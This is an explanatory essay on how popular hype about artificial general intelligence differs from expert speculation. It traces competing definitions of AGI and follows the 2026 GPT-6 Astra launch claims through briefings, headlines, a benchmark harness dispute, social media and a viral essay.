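# Popular Hype About AGI and How It Differs from Expert Speculation

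## What do AGI, hype and expert speculation mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI and several other companies are trying to build it. People disagree about whether anyone has succeeded yet and, if not, how soon someone will. Claims on both points now reach a very large audience, mostly non-experts who, however well educated, lack the technical background to check them. Researchers and forecasters also speculate about AGI, and their conclusions are sometimes as startling as the headlines.

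Most current claims about AGI concern language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word in a passage. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this narrow task has broad results because predicting well takes both grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. For example, knowing that glass breaks helps a model finish a sentence about a glass falling on concrete. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and the resulting chatbot can translate a letter or write computer code, although nobody built it for either job.

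Researchers measure these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark score is direct evidence about those tasks, but a claim about general intelligence needs a further argument, which is easy to skip. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a programmer two hours, its time horizon at 50% is two hours. Its horizon at 80% would be shorter, so the figure means little without the success rate.

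### From a book title to a company's mission

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper warned that new technologies could upset the military balance between states. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples ranged from managing a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

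That use went largely unnoticed. In the blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which they knew would annoy colleagues. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was lukewarm about the new name, conceding that no real intelligence is ever totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

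The researchers who took up the term were few and somewhat embarrassed. Goertzel told Musser that after the field's disappointments in the 1990s, people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". He helped to organise a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), he recalled finding at the workshop that many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He also said that a main aim of his campaign was to make it easier to attract funds and collaborators for his own work. AGI was a fundraising term almost from the beginning, although there is some truth in the view that it was a scientific term that business later corrupted.

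OpenAI put AGI at the centre of its charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported on it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, repeats the definition almost word for word and announces a new legal structure, which they said was meant in particular to raise more capital. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. For a time, the arrival of AGI would also have triggered terms in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. This was no longer the case by September 2026, when Greg Brockman, the company's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era"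 and, as Siegler (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### Several definitions, several verdicts

The charter defines AGI in economic terms, so deciding whether a system qualifies requires evidence of how much paid work it does better than people, and with how little supervision. Exam results cannot show this. "Most" could mean most hours, most wages or most kinds of job, and economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as bricklaying as well as desk jobs such as bookkeeping.

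Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, draw on psychology instead. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mind. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition based on a century of test results, and adapt psychological tests to measure them in AI. Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total score, and 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain recently learned information. A system with zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90%, which is short of AGI. Newer models have followed, but the method still shows how uneven a machine's abilities can be. Hendrycks and colleagues note that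 they measure "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI, and that a score does not directly predict which jobs machines will take.

On a third view, AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. He thinks many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Other researchers do not accept that such breadth is enough. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than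 people do from far less reading, whereas today's models are trained on most of the internet.

AGI can also be defined by occupations, as machines able to take over whole jobs. The choice of definition makes a large difference to forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites survey results in which AI experts gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same odds for the full automation of labour by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart even though occupations consist of tasks, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the wording of the question.

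Suppose someone had announced in late 2025 that GPT-5 was AGI. The announcement would have been true on the view of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, by which AGI had already existed for two years. It would have been false by the measure of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored 57%. It would have been plainly false by the occupations standard, and nobody had the labour evidence to judge it by the definition in OpenAI's charter. All four assessments are compatible with the same facts about GPT-5.

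Aguilera Briones ran a more systematic version of this exercise, using several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The psychological approach and one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the economic approach was inconclusive without labour data. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. The disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss, and better machines may not end it. Aguilera Briones argues that calling something intelligent is partly praise, so people who value different things will keep disagreeing about what counts as intelligent.

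Some researchers would stop using humans as the yardstick for AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way", so matching it cannot make a machine general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. This seems right about the word "general", and Goertzel had conceded much of it. But most people who ask about AGI want to know when machines will be able to do what they themselves do, and that question requires a comparison with humans. In practice, anyone who makes a claim about AGI should say which threshold they mean.

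### What makes a claim hype

A vague definition makes exaggeration easier, but vagueness and exaggeration are different faults. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, which draws mainly on medicine, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype in science as inappropriately optimistic exaggeration. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as inappropriate. A prediction is not hype merely because it goes beyond the evidence. All science goes beyond its data, and a scientist who refused to make any prediction would be of little use to the patients, investors and governments who want to know what will happen next.

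Intemann considers exaggeration inappropriate when it defeats the purposes that matter most to a particular audience, or when the evidence is too weak given the harm that a mistake would do. The audience matters because experts who review a grant proposal know how to discount its promises, while most newspaper readers do not. A sentence that is tolerable in the proposal may therefore be hype in a newspaper.

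Intemann discusses a 2016 *Washington Post* story whose headline described researchers as "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and its design could test only whether the treatment was safe. The article mentioned the small numbers and limited purpose, but its headline and emphasis invited readers to conclude that the treatment worked. Omission can have the same effect. A post that celebrated GPT-5's full marks for mathematics on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues would be misleading if it left out the model's zero for memory, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

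Hype therefore differs from lying, because people can exaggerate sincerely and without saying anything false. Intemann treats the blood-testing company Theranos, which fabricated claims about what its technology could do, as a case of fraud. Hype also differs from error. A forecaster who had good reasons to give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by a certain year did nothing wrong if it didn't arrive, while someone who declared it certain without evidence was hyping even if it did. Hype differs from optimism too, because a person can have solid grounds for expecting good things.

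Pessimistic exaggeration is harder to classify. Intemann calls it "alarmism" when it is inappropriately pessimistic and distinguishes it from hype, but notes that other scholars use one word for both. At least one experiment on AI news also treats them together. *The hype effect* defines hype as framing that exaggerates or amplifies, and it varied the intensity of hype separately from whether the news was good or bad. The broader usage suits AGI better because a warning that a product may soon overpower humanity also advertises the product's power. Hype, in this sense, is a claim, whether a promise or a threat, stated more strongly or more certainly than the evidence available at the time supports, in a way that raises attention or expectations.

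Hype in this sense can't be measured directly. Some researchers count how often news stories mention benefits and risks, but Intemann points out that a story that dwells on benefits may be right about them. Reasonable people can also disagree about whether a claim is hype because they demand different amounts of evidence. When the biologist Patricia Hunt warned about a chemical in baby bottles based on limited studies in mice, industry representatives called it alarmism. Others thought the evidence was sufficient, given who would be harmed if she was right.

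### The speaker and the claim

Informed speculation is a claim about an uncertain future, with its terms, reasons and uncertainty set out clearly enough for others to test it. A good timeline, or forecast of when AI will reach some defined level, spreads its probability over many years and includes the reasons for doing so. The survey answers above partly meet this standard, since they include a definition and odds, but a median year contains no reasons.

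This definition does not include credentials. How well a claim is supported is a separate question from who is making it, though people often judge the support by the speaker. Four invented speakers show how credentials and support can fail to match.

| | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | An engineer at an AI company: "I put 30% on AI doing every task of a remote office worker by 2030. My reason is the growth in time horizons. If that stalls for a year, I will halve the number." | A professor of computer science: "Machines will never match human intelligence. Everyone in the field knows it." |
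| **Non-expert** | A schoolteacher: "Surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat us at every task by 2027. I can't improve on that, so I use it." | The host of a video channel: "AGI is already here and the labs are hiding it. Office jobs are finished." |

The engineer's claim is bold and the professor's sounds sober, yet the engineer has given listeners something to check and the professor has given them only a title. The teacher has no technical knowledge at all, but has borrowed a figure, reported it with its definition and been honest about where it came from. (The figure is real; Aguilera Briones quotes it from the same survey results.)

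Who is speaking still matters. Someone who cannot follow the argument has good reason to trust the engineer over the video host, because an engineer is more likely to have reasons, even unstated ones. But this is indirect evidence, and it should count for less once the reasons are public and others have examined them. Technical knowledge is also not the only relevant credential. An engineer who builds language models may never have tracked the accuracy of their own predictions. Superforecasters are chosen for a measured record of accurate forecasts, but these are usually about near-term events such as elections, and a superforecaster may know very little about how a language model works.

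## How does a claim that AGI is near reach the general public?

Most people hear claims about AGI secondhand. An executive makes a claim at a briefing, or an insider hints at one online. Trade reporters write it up within minutes, general news outlets shorten it, podcasters and video makers discuss the short version, and eventually people repeat it in conversation. Distorting the claim rarely requires lying, because people leave out what looks like a detail, often the speaker's definition of AGI, the conditions behind a test result, or the word "might".

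OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good case to follow because several reporters quoted the original remarks at length, so readers can compare them with the later versions.

### Rumours before the launch

Talk about a new model usually starts before the company has announced anything. Anonymous "leak" accounts on X and Reddit post hints about what the labs are building. Some have real sources and others guess, and followers have no good way to tell which are which. Wrong guesses do an account little harm, since followers tend to remember the hits and forget the misses. The account gains an audience, and X pays some popular accounts for the attention they attract. The company also gets publicity without having to defend the claims.

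In September 2023 Jimmy Apples, one of the best-known leak accounts, posted that AGI had been "achieved internally", meaning inside OpenAI. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same thing in a Reddit comment, then edited it to say that he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce AGI that way. Regular readers of the forum knew the rumour and could recognise the joke, but anyone who saw only a screenshot of the unedited comment would see the head of OpenAI stating that AGI exists.

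In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). Later that month he called the AGI hype on X "out of control", according to the newsletter Project Flux.

Some rumours turn out to be right, which makes all of them more believable. Franzen (2026) began *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, VentureBeat's story on the Astra launch, with "The rumors were true, all of them (and then some)", giving credit to every leak account, including any that had guessed wrong.

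### From the briefing to the headlines

Days before the launch, Altman said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term". *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by a bot, has the fullest wording. The Guardian put the second phrase directly under its headline, which the aggregator AInauten copied in *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*.

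Altman had made such varied statements about AGI that reporters could have quoted him in support of almost any story. In August 2025 he had called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", according to The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025), but he added that it could not keep learning after its release, which he thought an AGI should do. On another podcast he said that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, was close to the threshold. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn included the claim that AGI was near in the headline of *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

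On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters on Astra. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler). He also speculated about when people might later decide that AGI had arrived, saying "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). His strongest statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there" (NDTV, citing The Verge), but he left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended the call with "Welcome to the AGI era."

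So Brockman gave a personal opinion, a guess about how people will see 2026 in hindsight, an invitation to disagree, and a slogan. The slogan was the shortest of these and the only one without a hedge. Siegler predicted the same day that "every headline is going to be that quote", and many were. Reporters don't deserve all the blame for this, because Brockman supplied the unhedged version himself.

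OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was more careful. It calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and lists dozens of test results, but does not claim that the model is AGI. Brockman may well have meant every hedge, but OpenAI still benefited by getting headlines about AGI without publishing a claim that anyone could hold it to.

The first stories appeared almost simultaneously. VentureBeat's is timestamped 18:00:12 UTC, and the one from Axios, where Fried works, 18:00:19. Franzen mentions that OpenAI supplied launch materials in advance. Companies often do this under an embargo, an agreement that nobody publishes before a set hour. Reporters get time to prepare and avoid being last. In return, the company gets its framing to readers before outsiders have had much chance to test the product. OpenAI had released Astra only to a limited set of organisations, so most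 reporters could not try it.

Their headlines that day differed in how much of the hedging they kept. Franzen and Fried both led with the slogan in quotation marks. Fried then explained that Brockman was leaving users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended by noting that the story was still developing. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, presented the claim as a personal opinion, writing that one of the founders "thinks AGI is here", although the company "isn't officially calling" it that. Constantin's headline presented the opinion as an event, with Brockman saying that AGI "has arrived". Brockman's sentence about leaving it up to the reader appears two paragraphs below.

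The coverage conveyed the definition of AGI even less faithfully than the hedges. Franzen used the one in OpenAI's charter, and Constantin used the company's looser "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system able to do "all economically valuable work", but the charter's word is "most". The three writers therefore gave three different thresholds for the same announcement. OpenAI also left GDPval, its own test of paid professional tasks, out of the results tables on its launch page, although GDPval would have been the most relevant evidence for the charter's definition.

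### How closely news follows its source

Researchers have measured how exaggeration passes from press releases into news most thoroughly in health reporting. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from twenty leading British universities with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. A third of the releases claimed cause and effect more strongly than the paper did, and 40% gave readers more direct advice. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. For advice, the figures were 58% and 17%.

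Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the press releases universities sent them. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. The study also found little evidence that exaggerated releases won more coverage.

Adams and colleagues (2019) followed this with a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices submitted 312 releases, and the researchers suggested changes to a random selection. Some suggestions aligned the headline and main claim with the evidence, and others added an explicit caveat, such as a statement that the study could not show cause and effect. Press officers could ignore the suggestions, and many did, so the differences between the randomised groups were small. In the groups with aligned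 releases, 56% of news stories had headlines that fitted the evidence, compared with 52% in the other groups.

The gaps were much wider when the researchers compared releases by what they actually contained, although that comparison was not randomised. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did, and 32% of the time when it did not. About 20% of news stories included a caveat when the release had one, and practically none did when it lacked one. Careful releases received about as much coverage as the others.

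The percentages describe health news and shouldn't be applied to AGI. Sumner and colleagues could also compare each story with a published paper, but there is no paper to check "we're there" against. Still, news about AGI very likely also depends on the wording of its source, and the dependence may be stronger when reporters can't test the product. In Astra's case, the trial suggests that Brockman's spoken hedges were unlikely to be reported alongside a five-word slogan, since only a fifth of stories repeat a caveat that a press officer has written out for them. A more modest slogan would probably have improved the accuracy of the coverage more than several extra hedges.

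### Summaries of summaries

Coverage further from the briefing used firmer wording. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* said that Brockman "didn't mince words", then gave a quotation that begins "For me personally". Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* presented this one executive's opinion as the company's position, stating under its headline that "OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival of AGI".

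Sina's *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代”* (2026) went a little further, reporting that OpenAI had "announced" that Astra had reached the industry's most sought-after milestone. The Chinese portal was republishing an article from the site IT Home, which was summarising Business Insider.

Cutting a text can change its meaning as much as rewording it. Siegler's original post was sarcastic. It answered the question of whether AGI was here with Brockman's "yes" and then, in the next paragraph, "Well, yes-ish", followed by the hedged quotations. The version on the site OODA Loop cuts these qualifications and goes straight to "It's settled then." A reader who knows Siegler may still recognize the sarcasm, but the passages that showed it are gone. The blog post by a bot ends with AGI "officially here", several paragraphs after quoting Altman's view that the term is irrelevant.

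Aggregators gain a page of content for almost no work, and software has reduced that work further. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models produced from scientific papers and abstracts. The worst models turned limited findings into broader ones in 26% to 73% of their summaries, depending on the model. In a comparison with summaries by human experts, the machine summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. The study covered only scientific texts, and newer models may do better. But dropping a qualifier such as "in this sample" is the same error that turns "might be about this model" into "is about this model".

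Some stories kept their hedges. ThePrint's *GPT-6 Astra is here. What OpenAI's new model can do* (2026) told Indian readers that the release "could later be seen as" the arrival of AGI. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said only that the model was getting "closer to" AGI, a weaker claim than Brockman's. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026), a forum post relaying Fried's article, kept the bold headline but also the "may". A dozen headlines can't establish how often hedges disappear, but they do show that a short, quickly written story can keep one.

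General news outlets also select which claims reach the public, and prominent people are easier to report on than technical arguments. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2025), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from the year centred on ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose about tenfold in the six months after the launch, and coverage increasingly focused on experts and political leaders. The study did not measure exaggeration, but its findings help explain why a remark by a famous executive becomes news even when nothing new has happened.

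### Jensen Huang removes the hedge

On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The post had passed 10 million views by Monday morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's campus there.

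The wording went from "it might be about this model" to "we're there" to "AGI has arrived". The speaker had changed, but no new evidence about Astra's general ability had appeared that would justify the stronger claim. Nvidia, which sells the chips, put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Nvidia also announced a partnership under which OpenAI will install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Huang's post mentioned that 400,000 more GPUs were "coming online next", and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* says he seemed to be "just trying to sell" them.

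Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a financial interest in claiming that Astra is AGI. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want his definition and evidence, and his September post gave neither. He had given a definition in March, when he declared on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved. He meant an AI able to create a billion-dollar company, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He didn't mention that test in September, and according to TechSpot, he had described AGI as a senseless milestone on an earnings call shortly before the post.

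Many outlets repeated the claim as a declaration. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, by Revell (2026) at Fox Business, is typical, and it attributes the claim to Huang accurately. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived'* called AGI "a vague term", and the Free Press Journal in India noted that researchers were already disputing the claim. Roytburg found that Nvidia's share price fell 2% on the first day of trading after the post, though shares in companies more dependent on OpenAI rose.

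Even the simplest fact in the post, the number of chips, was misreported. Huang first wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 chips, then deleted that post and wrote 100,000. He attached the figure to the name of a product, NVLink72, that links 72 chips in one rack. PC Gamer took it to mean 100,000 server racks, or 7.2 million chips. OpenAI's own statements referred to more than 100,000 chips, so PC Gamer's reading was about 72 times too high. Most readers could not have noticed the error, because both numbers are very large.

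On the same Sunday, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Altman reposted the essay, but neither he nor Pachocki used Huang's wording.

### The score that needed a footnote

The evidence that looked strongest for the AGI headlines was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and goals for itself. Ordinary people can solve all the games. A near-perfect score on something called "ARC-AGI" sounds like proof of AGI. An earlier version caused the same confusion in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on it and some people asked whether AGI had arrived. Fortune (2024) reported that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, answered with a flat no.

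The 99.9% depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation behind the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI built for its models, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. With that second harness, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

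Both results are real, and developers can use the same features in their own products. But the comparison in OpenAI's launch table was misleading. It put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed the settings used for Astra. OpenAI knew how much they mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still an enormous improvement in one generation, and a writer could have impressed readers with it honestly.

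ARC Prize added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it expects a future AGI to solve the games under the standard conditions. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's praise for Astra, including the phrase "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but omits this caveat.

The test condition was public from the first day, and some people reported it. Buntz (2026) gave both results in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, which goes on to mention the almost perfect score with OpenAI's adapter. The programmer Willison also gave both numbers on his blog. Others reported the condition later. Forlini's article carries a clarification about it dated 4 September, and The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated the unequal comparison.

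That article also describes how Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. The page listed Astra's rate of hallucination (invented answers) on one internal test as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the test run and setup. Some of the edits favoured its competitors, so deliberate manipulation is not the only possible explanation. But a reporter who copied the table before one of these edits would have published a figure that OpenAI then changed.

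These corrections worked because people can check a score against its source. Nobody could issue a similar correction for "I do think we're there", because Brockman did think so and the headlines that quoted him were accurate.

### Podcasts, clips and feeds

Podcasts ought to preserve hedges better than headlines do, since guests have hours to explain themselves. Companies now treat podcasters much as they treat the press. Brockman, for example, discussed Astra before its announcement with the newsletter and podcast Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. But quoting a single sentence can remove the hedges. After Huang appeared on Fridman's podcast in March, Tom's Guide ran the headline *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. In the same episode, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". The article reported this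 too, but anyone who saw only the headline would have missed it.

The same thing happened to Altman. Windows Central took a headline from his remark on another podcast that AGI might have "whooshed by", and complained in the article that executives gave the term a different meaning every time. In January 2025, PYMNTS, a trade site for the payments industry, put the headline *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* on an interview in which he called AGI "a very sloppy term".

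People often share news on social media without reading past the headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. About three quarters of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. The study focused on political content, which people may share out of loyalty. If the rate for AI news is even half as high, many people who share an article will not see a caveat in its fourth paragraph.

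*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of what spreads online, traced about 126,000 stories tweeted by some three million people between 2006 and 2017. It classified the stories as true or false using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts did not explain the gap, because they spread both kinds about equally. False stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) later showed that most differences in the pattern of spread disappear when the true and false stories being compared were shared by equal numbers of people. The simplest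 reading is that people were more likely to pass false stories on, not that those stories spread by a different route.

This work supports only by analogy the argument people often cite it for, that AGI hype must spread faster than sober discussion. Fact-checkers had given a verdict on every story in the sample, whereas "AGI has arrived" is true on some definitions and false on others. Twitter has also changed its name, owner and methods of ranking posts since 2017. The part about novelty plausibly applies to AGI, because "AGI has arrived" is news, while "a new model is much better at some things and we disagree about what to call it" is roughly what people heard last time.

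Video makers and other influencers have an interest in novelty because platforms and sponsors reward attention. Most also work without editors. *Behind the Screens* (2024), a survey conducted for UNESCO, found that 62% of 500 online creators in 45 countries did not rigorously check information before sharing it. The true share may be higher, since people tend to describe their own behaviour favourably. The creators covered many subjects, but the result probably applies to those who cover AI, though a specialist with a technical audience has more reason to be careful than a lifestyle channel making one video on AGI. A clip of under a minute also has room for the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" but not for Brockman's hedges.

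### The last step, between friends

Claims that AGI is near also spread through private conversation. Some public writing is meant to be passed on this way, like Matt Shumer's widely shared 2026 essay, and a dramatic personal story such as Jacob Coxon's resignation thread is easy to retell. Private retelling is the hardest part of the process for researchers to observe, but they have imitated it in the laboratory.

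In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), the first person in each chain of ten read about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical used in household products, then told a second person, who told a third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended with quite different accounts. People passed on the impression of danger better than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed, which then influenced the next person.

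Most of the participants presumably had no strong feelings about triclosan beforehand. People who talk about AGI with friends often do have strong feelings about it, from films or from worry about their jobs, which should make the adjustment larger if anything. Someone who fears for their job, or who has been looking forward to AGI, may well hear "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and remember only that AGI has arrived.

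## Why do such claims persuade readers who cannot check them?

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the 26-year-old head of a small AI company, posted an essay on X, *Something Big Is Happening*, that soon circulated in offices well outside the technology industry. Shumer (2026) told office workers that AI had already taken over the technical part of his job and that their jobs would be next. The essay is a useful case because he wrote it for non-experts and later events have tested some of its claims. The abridged version in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), never uses the term AGI, but it calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work", which means much the same thing.

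Shumer said he wrote the essay for his parents after struggling to explain the latest models to them over Super Bowl weekend. His father is a lawyer a few years from retirement. In a New York magazine interview, which QOSHE reposted as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), Shumer said most good writing on the subject is "written for nerds by nerds". Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought the essay worked mainly because a layperson could understand it. A columnist at The Information, whose own mother doesn't use X, objected that it was the wrong place to reach anybody's parents.

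Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, counted 4,783 words in the essay, which had passed 80 million views on X within about ten days. New York magazine called X's metrics "not-always-reliable", though, and far fewer people will have read the essay to the end, since a view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen.

### Five claims and what became of them

Shumer's most vivid claim was that he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to a finished product that is "usually perfect". Readers had only his word for this. The blogger Rajat Kumar points out in *Something Big Is Being Sold* that Shumer didn't name an app, say how complex it was, or report what happened when other people used it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, called the essay "weaponized hype" in *About that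 Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. Marcus cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had found the coding tool Claude Code perfect on some days and maddening on others. It once replaced the correct sound recordings in Piper's language app with subtly wrong ones.

Olson replied by citing a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. The trial was run by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Its tools were about a year older than the ones Shumer described, so it can't refute him. But the programmers believed that AI was making them faster, which is a good reason to distrust any programmer's unaided impression. Later in February, METR reported that AI now seemed to save developers time, but the estimate was uncertain because many developers avoided tasks they would have to do without AI.

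Even Marcus conceded that something had changed, and quoted a skilled programmer who recognised Shumer's experience but kept adding the word "sometimes". Metz (2026), in *A.I. Isn’t Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*, drew on interviews with more than 50 researchers, programmers and other specialists, and reported that coding systems still needed extensive oversight. Shumer was right that the tools had improved sharply, but he should have said how often they failed.

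His second claim was a forecast that AI would work independently for days within a year, weeks within two and months within three. The full essay reached this by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, which had reached about five hours and were doubling every four to seven months. The arithmetic is sound, because even doubling every seven months turns five hours into about 16 after a year, or two working days, and into roughly a working month after three years.

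Marcus objected that Shumer had left out two conditions: METR's headline figure is the horizon at 50% success, and its tasks come mostly from software. Both omissions matter to a lawyer wondering about a job in law. The success rate matters less to the trend itself, because METR's chart for 80% success has the same exponential shape, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

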